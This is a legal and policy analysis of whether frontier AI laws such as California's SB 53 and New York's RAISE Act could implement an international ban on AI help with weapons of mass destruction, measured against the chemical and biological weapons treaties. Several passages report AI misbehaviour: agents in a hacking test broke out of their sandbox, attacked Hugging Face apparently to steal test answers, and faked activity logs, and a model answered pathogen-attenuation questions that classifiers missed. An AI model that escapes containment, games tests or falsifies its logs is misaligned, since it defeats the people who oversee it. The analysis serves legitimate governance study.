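# Could Existing Frontier AI Laws Implement an International Ban on AI Weapons Assistance?

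## What must a national law do to implement a weapons ban?

A weapons-assistance ban is a proposed international rule that would forbid AI systems from meaningfully helping anyone make or use weapons of mass destruction. Scientists and campaign groups have proposed several versions since 2024, but none is in force as of December 2026.

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers of the most capable AI models to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the federal government. If states agreed on a ban, each would need an implementing law, which is a national law that carries out a state's duty under international law. A government that already had a frontier AI law might well cite it as proof of compliance. Whether other states should accept that proof depends on what an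 implementing law must do. Because there is no AI treaty to consult, the best guide is the law on biological and chemical weapons, which has required national implementation since 1975.

### The basic terms

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. These weapons differ considerably in how they are made and how many people they can kill, but policy documents usually treat them together.

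The AI laws deal with foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains once on broad data and that people then use for many purposes, from writing code to answering questions about virology. Lawmakers often identify the most powerful ones by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate for an ordinary language model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data comes to 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 operations, which is the threshold in the US state laws. Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

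Training compute is a rough guide to danger, though. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) saw two risks. General-purpose language models give a wider range of people access to biological knowledge and problem-solving, while specialised biological design tools may extend what an already skilled group can do. The Center for Health Security (2025) also distinguishes frontier models with broad abilities from models trained mainly on biological data. A specialised model can be far smaller than a chatbot, so a threshold based on training compute may cover general-purpose models but miss specialised ones.

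Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with the other sources open to them. A model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. One way to measure uplift is to give two groups of novices the same task, let one group use the internet and the other use the internet plus the model, and compare their success rates. If 10% succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. A legal text that forbids "substantial" uplift has to specify which measure applies and how large it may be.

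Developers look for such abilities by red-teaming, in which testers pose as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model. They usually publish some of the results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its abilities, risks and safeguards. After these tests, several frontier laboratories released their models with added restrictions because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons, according to an industry safety report cited in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

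The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) recounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first documented misuse that could support bioweapons development in September 2026. Google reported a single user who tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude answered the user's questions because the research was about attenuation, the weakening of a pathogen, as vaccine makers do. The company's classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, did not block the exchange. Any ban on "assistance" would have to specify whether it prohibits such an answer.

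### What a ban might say

The earliest of the well-known proposals is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series between leading scientists from China and the West. The statement rules out any AI system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or that breaches the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The scientists presented the idea to senior Chinese officials the next day, and FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials were enthusiastic.

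In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. One of its example red lines would prohibit deploying "AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". The campaign says it endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

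The two similar wordings would make quite different laws. The scientists' version concerns what a system can do for someone, so it could cover a model before deployment. The campaign's example applies only once a developer deploys the model. "Substantially increase" sets a threshold of uplift, whereas "facilitate" sets none and could, on a literal reading, cover a good chemistry tutor. The scientists' version refers to designing weapons, but anyone who wants a biological weapon must also obtain the agent, grow it and spread it. A model could help with all of those steps without designing anything.

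Both texts leave most of the implementation to national law. IDAIS calls for governments to register models and training runs above a threshold of compute or capability, and for access to world markets to depend on whether a country's rules pass an international audit. Developers would have to show that their models do not cross the red lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes that states write a treaty into domestic law, with regulators who license advanced systems, compulsory safety audits and severe penalties. An international body would check the results.

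Later work has not produced a settled text. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists CBRN threats as one of seven areas for red lines, but notes that its specific recommendations do not represent full consensus among the participants. Governments are even further from agreement. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), though they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled AI talks for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

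In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), security analyst James Lewis (2026) thinks the effort to negotiate an agreement is disconnected from reality. The parties would have to see the same threat, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They would also have to agree that it needs a response, but China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. The group would have to be small because each new participant makes agreement harder, but Russia, Europe and perhaps India would all want to take part. China might also join talks simply to slow American progress.

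Lewis doubts that controls on biological weapons could work even if states agreed to them, because the equipment has too many innocent uses (earlier negotiators considered restrictions on breweries) and remote verification is difficult unless the inspected state consents. He adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI changes only how easy they are to make. He overstates the record by counting attacks on one salad bar and one subway car as the only uses of such weapons. This omits the Japanese army's plague attacks in China during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

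Lewis's doubts about negotiation are harder to answer, and the September summit, which achieved little, supports them. But he would rather supplement existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention than write a new one, and that would also require national law. Because treaties bind states, a duty added to the Convention would reach an AI developer only when a legislature turned it into a rule for companies, as with a new treaty. Lewis himself gives domestic legislation a modest role, saying it helps if it lends credibility to American proposals.

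### What the existing treaties demand of national law

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to take whatever national measures it needs to "prohibit and prevent" anyone from developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological weapons on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control (*Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office). The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It has 189 parties but no inspection body to check on them (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

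Prohibiting and preventing are separate duties. A state prohibits conduct by making it unlawful, and prevents it by acting before the harm, through licences, security rules for laboratories or export checks. A state that has a criminal statute but nobody to enforce it has met only the duty to prohibit. Article IV specifies little else. It does not mention criminal penalties, name an authority or set a deadline. The United States ratified in 1975 but had no dedicated criminal law on biological weapons until 1990.

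Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) covers help to others, but it is narrower than the UN summary, which describes a duty not to assist "anyone" in acquiring biological weapons. The article forbids transferring agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery to "any recipient whatsoever", while its duty not to assist refers to states, groups of states and international organisations. An AI model that explains a laboratory method to a private person transfers no equipment and assists no state. The parties have since agreed at review conferences that Article III covers recipients of every kind, including those below the level of the state, which narrows the gap but does not change the article's text.

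The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much more exact. Article I forbids a party to assist, encourage or induce "in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. A checklist for legislators from the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the treaty's inspections) includes this among the things a national law must forbid. Article VII requires each party to pass criminal laws that prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. The party must extend those laws to its own nationals anywhere in the world. It must also set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW and other parties, and tell the OPCW what laws and administrative measures it has adopted, a duty the OPCW explains in its guidance.

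VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from a London group that helps governments draft such laws, stresses both the penal part of Article VII and the Article VI duty to ensure that toxic chemicals serve only peaceful purposes. To meet that duty, states have to regulate and oversee the industry that handles the chemicals. According to *Information About the Convention*, published by India's National Authority (NACWC), facilities that make the chemicals on the treaty's lists submit declarations to their government and admit OPCW inspectors.

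The OPCW does not require any one form of law. Its *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) offers clauses as illustrations rather than as model provisions. The OPCW's *Legislation Compendium* shows that national laws vary widely, even among states that have reported comprehensive legislation. Albania has a single statute that names the Convention in its title. Andorra's entry includes its penal code, a decree on firearms, a law on industrial safety and a law on data protection. This variety helps the case for using AI laws. A statute written for another purpose, before anyone had the treaty in mind, can form part of a state's implementation if the state's laws together meet the treaty's requirements.

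UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, binds every UN member, including states that stayed outside these treaties. Its second paragraph requires states to adopt "appropriate effective laws" that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, and anyone who assists or finances such acts. The third paragraph requires states to account for sensitive materials, physically protect them, and maintain border checks and export controls.

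A private AI company is a non-state actor in the resolution's sense. Every UN member therefore already has a duty to make it illegal for such a company to deliberately help a customer build a nerve agent. A weapons-assistance ban would extend this to cases where the company's model helps the customer even though nobody at the company intended it.

The Council's 1540 Committee tracks each state's laws in a matrix. The rows list the acts to forbid and the controls to impose. For each of the three kinds of weapon, separate columns record whether a law exists and what means there are of enforcing it. An X means that the committee has found a relevant measure or the state has pointed to one. The committee warns that an X does not mean full compliance and that the matrices are not meant to measure compliance. They are still the nearest thing to a worldwide record of implementing laws on these weapons,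 and they show that the usual standard of proof is modest, requiring only an article number in a statute and a penalty attached to it.

Nuclear and radiological weapons fit this pattern less well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others get nuclear weapons, but it has no article on national criminal law like Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, have no prohibition treaty, and Resolution 1540 does not list them. However, the Nuclear Terrorism Convention of 2005 requires its parties to punish people who possess or use radioactive material with intent to kill. A ban on AI help with CBRN weapons would therefore have firm precedents for chemical weapons, looser ones for biological and nuclear weapons, and scattered ones for radiological weapons.

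### The US chemical weapons law of 1998

The United States implemented Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Congress passed the Act eighteen months after the country ratified the treaty in April 1997. OPCW inspectors did not reach American chemical plants until 2000.

The Act's central provision, now section 229 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to threaten to use one. It is also a crime to knowingly "assist or induce, in any way" another person to do so. The law applies to companies and public bodies as well as individuals. It covers conduct inside the United States, conduct by Americans abroad, and attacks abroad on Americans or on US government property. A court can impose any number of years in prison, or life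 imprisonment or death if someone dies. The government may also seek a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation.

The Act's definition of a chemical weapon follows the treaty's. It covers any toxic chemical or precursor, including those not yet invented, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose such as medicine, farming or research. Separate lists, called schedules, set out the chemicals that companies must report. The ban does not depend on these lists, so a chemist who invents a new nerve agent for use as a weapon has committed a crime even though it is not on any schedule.

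The rest of the Act covers administration and enforcement. It makes the State Department the National Authority. Companies must keep records and file reports, with a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each failure. International inspectors may enter private plants, with a warrant if the owner refuses consent, and an owner who obstructs them faces a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. Anyone who knowingly breaks the rules on records or inspections can go to prison for a year. The Act protects the business secrets that companies hand over, and punishes officials who leak them. It departs from the treaty in one respect, by letting the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

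The Act's ban on assistance, in section 229, applies only to those who act "knowingly". A developer that releases a general-purpose model does not know that a stranger will ask the model for help with a nerve agent, so the ban probably does not cover the ordinary case of a model that answers a question it should have refused. The Supreme Court has also read the Act's broad wording narrowly. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who had had an affair with her husband. The woman burned her thumb, and federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229. In 2014 the Court threw out the conviction, holding that Congress had not clearly meant the Act to cover a local assault. Courts would probably be just as cautious in reading a national law that forbade AI systems to "facilitate" weapons development in any way.

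### Seven tests for an implementing law

The treaties, Resolution 1540 and the 1998 Act together yield seven tests for any law a government might offer as implementing a weapons-assistance ban. An AI law need not pass all seven alone, because another statute can supply what it lacks, as in Andorra. The government must then name that statute.

1. A forbidden act. The law must make it unlawful to release or run a model that gives meaningful help with a CBRN weapon, and must say how much help is too much. Article IV and Article VII both use the word "prohibit". Whether a duty to assess and report could ever satisfy it is a separate dispute.

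2. The persons bound. Article VII covers everyone on a state's territory and its nationals abroad. Canada's act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention has a section that binds the Crown itself. The matching questions for an AI law are whether it reaches small developers, universities, foreign companies with local users, people who modify a model after its release, and the government's own laboratories.

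3. The models covered. Chemical weapons law forbids by purpose and uses lists only for monitoring. A threshold of training compute works like a schedule, and a law that applies only above the threshold leaves every smaller model outside the ban, including the specialised biological tools that worry experts most.

4. Penalties. The chemical weapons treaty requires criminal law, and the 1540 matrices record whether a state has it. Civil fines might satisfy the looser language of the Biological Weapons Convention. They would be a weak answer to a ban modelled on the chemical one, especially where the fine is small next to the developer's revenue.

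5. Means of detection. A state cannot prevent what it cannot see. The 1998 Act relies on records, reports and inspections. For AI the equivalents would be tests for uplift before release, monitoring of use afterwards, incident reports and protection for employees who speak up. A government also needs some way to notice a developer that reports nothing.

6. An authority with power to inspect. A National Authority can be a small office, but someone in the state must be able to demand documents, enter premises and test the product without relying on the company's word. Under a treaty with its own inspectors, that office would also have to let them in and pass information to them, which raises the question of what it may lawfully share.

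7. Durability. No treaty article spells this out, but it follows from how long the duties last. Both weapons conventions are of unlimited duration, and a state that wants to leave must give about three months' notice. Until then it cannot plead its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform, under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A measure that one official can revoke overnight, that expires on a fixed date, or that a higher level of government can override gives other states little to rely on.

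## What does California's SB 53 require on weapons risk?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the first US law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since copied its main definitions.

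California nearly enacted a law much closer to a ban. SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models, when "[s]maller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He then commissioned academics to advise on a different approach. The resulting law, SB 53, also covers only the largest models, and it drops the prohibition. The last briefing for legislators before it passed, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), describes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

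### The definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53's requirements on weapons all depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

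- gives "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is wider in two ways than the red lines that scientists and campaigners have proposed. "Creation or release" covers producing and spreading an agent as well as designing it. The definition also includes risks from developing, storing and using a model, so a risk can count as catastrophic before anyone outside the company has access to the model.

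SB 53's casualty threshold makes it much narrower than the weapons treaties, which have no minimum number of victims. If an AI developer foresaw an attack on the scale of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed or sickened 22 people, the risk would count as catastrophic only if the property damage exceeded $1 billion. But the threshold applies to the risk rather than the outcome, so a developer must consider what a weapon could do before anyone builds it.

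It is unclear what counts as a single incident. Suppose a long conversation with a model teaches someone to make a toxin, and that person poisons 20 people in each of three cities over a month. The 60 victims pass the threshold if the incident is the model's assistance, but not if each poisoning is a separate incident. The wording slightly favours the first reading, because the incident has to involve the model providing assistance.

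The most important phrase in the definition is "expert-level assistance", which the statute does not define. The natural meaning is help of the quality an expert could give. The Assembly committee's analysis supports that reading by describing the listed dangers as things that used to require expert knowledge. Expert-level assistance is different from uplift. A model could give expert-level help to a trained virologist who learns nothing from it, while a weaker model could help a novice avoid the one mistake that would have ended the attempt. The statute also doesn't say which expert sets the level, who could be anyone from a new chemistry graduate to someone who spent a career in a weapons programme.

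The definition partly captures the idea of uplift by excluding risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website to show that information was already available, but not a rival's chatbot. Newsom's advisers had recommended focusing on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from tools such as search engines. The committee's example contrasts a search engine that leads someone to information about deadly pathogens with a model that synthesises the information and guides the user through making a pathogen.

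A second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, but not of state or foreign governments. The last exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This changes little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure a developer whose chatbot only passed a file to a specialised biological design tool.

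SB 53 also doesn't define "material", "serious injury" or any of the four kinds of weapon. The federal chemical weapons act of 1998 defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, but a California court would have to decide for itself whether a pesticide sprayed on a crowd counts. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, in line with its purposes. No state agency can settle these questions by regulation. From 2027 the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but this task doesn't include the definition of "catastrophic risk".

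### What developers must do

Most of SB 53's duties on weapons risk apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which is a foundation model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and other modifications. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Reports to the state go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

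| Matter | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Write, publish, implement and comply with one |
| Report at release | Basic facts about the model | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Internal use | No duty | Regular risk summaries to Cal OES |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing further |
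| Public statements | Nothing materially misleading about catastrophic risk | Nothing materially misleading about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation | An anonymous internal channel |

The frontier AI framework is the centre of the law. In it a large developer must describe how it approaches ten topics:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
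2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing whether a model reaches them
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft or tampering
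8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. internal governance to make sure all this happens
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets round oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of this requires a weapons assessment, so a developer with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations need not do one. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their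 results, the role of third-party evaluators and other steps it took under its framework. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, which probably allows them to withhold the most informative results of a weapons test. They must describe the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years.

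Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The statute sets no minimum for what an assessment must contain. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, point out that if a reporting duty arises only when a company assesses a risk, the company has a reason to assess less, or less carefully. The framework's tenth topic partly addresses this problem by requiring a large developer to at least have an approach to internal risk and follow it.

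The ban on misleading statements covers what developers tell the public about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A company would break the law if it reported that its model posed no weapons risk while holding test results that showed otherwise, but probably not if it ran a weak test and reported it accurately.

SB 53 gives special whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. Legislators removed contractors, so a biologist on staff who tests models for weapons risk would probably qualify, but one hired on contract for the same job would not. Qualifying employees may report a "specific and substantial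 danger" from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no rule. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, but the list does not include international inspectors. Other staff are covered by California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, and SB 53 does not necessarily make a dangerous release illegal.

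### The company writes the standard

SB 53 does not specify any test for weapons uplift, set an acceptable level of risk or bar the release of a model that does badly. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", and developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. The state can make a developer comply with its framework, but the developer decides what to promise in it.

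Suppose two large developers each have a model that raises novices' success rate on a sensitive laboratory task from 10% to 25%. One developer's framework rules out releasing any model that more than doubles novices' success rate, so it would break state law by releasing its model. The other developer's framework leaves the decision to senior staff, who will weigh the evidence. It can release its model, publish an accurate summary of the result and comply fully with the law.

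The law therefore rewards vague promises. A company with a firm rule can also relax it without anyone's approval. It has 30 days to publish the change, so it could release a model under the looser rule before the public sees the new wording. The release report would give some warning, because it must summarise the assessments made under the framework.

There is a reasonable case for writing the law this way, since a fixed weapons test written into law in 2025 might well have been out of date by the end of 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an evidence dilemma in which legislators who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 addresses this by relying on companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their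 claims.

SB 53 relies on developers' own reports and gives the state little power to verify them. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send, but it has no power under the law to demand documents, enter premises or test a model. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom has since signed separate bills on independent audits, so other California laws may come to provide some of the verification that SB 53 lacks.

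The first of the ten topics offers the most promising link to an international ban. If states agreed on a standard test for weapons uplift, every large developer in California would have to describe how it incorporates international standards into its framework. But a company could say that it gives the test little weight. The legislature would have to amend the law to make the test binding.

### Incidents that developers must report

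A critical safety incident is any of four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke this.

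Weapons help fits most naturally under the materialised risk category, which requires harm. If a model gives a user a working method for a nerve agent and the police arrest the user before any attack, no catastrophic risk has materialised, so the developer does not have to report the case to Cal OES. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it requires a critical safety incident that "poses an imminent risk" to life. Anthropic published cases of bioweapons-related misuse in September 2026, and SB 53 did not require it to report them, provided nobody was harmed.

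One passage in the committee's analysis supports the opposite reading. It uses a developer's discovery that its model helped develop a bioweapon as an example of an incident that the developer must take straight to law enforcement. California courts sometimes use such analyses to resolve ambiguity, and a lawyer might argue that the existence of a bioweapon is already a harm. That argument would be hard to win because, according to the same analysis, amendments had narrowed several categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

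Deception is the only category that doesn't require an injury, but it has several other conditions. A model that openly answers a user's question about pathogens doesn't fall into this category because it hasn't deceived anyone. The incident might qualify if the model hid the conversation from the developer's monitoring.

A hack in July 2026 showed how hard these conditions are to meet. During an internal test of hacking ability, agents running on two OpenAI models broke out of their closed environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena checked the incident against each condition of the deception category. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, though nobody outside the company knew at that point whether they had hidden their actions. The exception for tests arguably did not apply,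 because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. The hardest condition to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk, because the attack injured nobody and did limited damage. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

State officials agreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, an outside investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

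OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. This would cover another hack like the one in July, but would not change how the law treats help with weapons.

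Even when an incident qualifies, the developer need only report the date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. Because reporting takes so little work, Arnold and Llerena want a lower threshold. Developers would report unexpected findings that indicate advanced capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, without waiting for casualties. This rule would be more useful for a weapons-assistance ban, since the main reason for reporting is to let a government act before an attack.

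### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and it is a much smaller share for the leading laboratories. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the computing cost of training for a first offence.

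Smaller frontier developers have duties under SB 53 but face no civil penalty under this provision. The Attorney General might be able to sue them under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue developers of either size.

California relied on older law in responding to the Hugging Face attack. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about it. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) describes the suit as a case under the Unfair Competition Law. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites that law and the state's public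 nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which is close to the conduct SB 53 penalises. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the Attorney General's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Under the older laws, the state can ask a court to order a company to change how it works, as Bonta is doing with OpenAI, whereas SB 53's penalty provision lets it seek only money. If a developer released a model that gave people expert help with weapons, California would have to use general laws like the older ones to get it withdrawn.

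## What do the New York and Illinois laws change?

California's governor vetoed a ban on releasing dangerous models. New York's governor signed one, then signed a replacement without it three months later.

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 12 June 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on 19 December on the condition that legislators pass agreed changes bringing it closer to California's law (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). She signed the follow-up law, known in New York as a chapter amendment, on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This amendment, S8828, replaced the entire June text.

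The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law, so the release ban may technically have been in force for eight days before the amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027. From that date, developers will have to comply only with the new text.

### The release ban that New York dropped

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June, had a one-sentence ban on large developers deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result from a CBRN weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.

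The ban on deploying dangerous models covered public release and also a company's own use of a model, except when the use was for purposes such as development, evaluation or legal compliance. It also applied to models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model with the help of a larger one, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The final text has no rule on distilled models.

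Most importantly, New York's June text would have banned unreasonably risky releases even if the developer's own framework allowed them. SB 53, by contrast, only requires a developer to follow its own framework when deciding whether to release a model. Under the June text, the Attorney General could have challenged a release in court, and the court could have issued an injunction against the developer and fined it up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for a later violation.

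The clause only partly fits the Future of Privacy Forum's classification of it as strict liability, which means liability without proof of fault. A developer could have been liable without knowing about the risk, but the word "unreasonable" would have led a court to ask what a careful developer would have done, which is close to a test of fault.

The ban was weaker against weapons assistance than it looks, because the June text had a special test for harm inflicted by a person, such as someone who releases a nerve agent with a chatbot's help. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, if the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and if better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. The second condition would have been the hardest to prove. A developer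 with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that one of them might try to poison a crowd, but it would deny that an attack was a *probable* result of releasing the model.

The final text of New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires only that the model would materially contribute to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the final text drops the earlier language on probable consequences and substantial factors. In that respect, New York now defines the danger more broadly than it did in June 2025, but it no longer prohibits releasing a model that poses it.

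| Matter | New York text of June 2025 | Final New York text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons harm covered | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon, with 100 or more victims or $1 billion in damage | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one, with more than 50 victims or over $1 billion in damage |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No rule |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Developer describes its own |
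| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Attorney General may seek an injunction | The Act provides only for fines |

The replacement also narrowed what developers must report. Under the June text, they would have had to report unauthorised use of a model or the critical failure of a safety control if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. If a user had got past a model's filters and obtained a working method for a nerve agent, the developer would probably have had to tell the state within 72 hours. The final text adopts California's four kinds of incident, so the same case will usually go unreported unless the user then hurts someone.

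The amendment's opening findings express the hope that developers will take "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but its operative sections don't require them to.

### How the final New York text differs from California's

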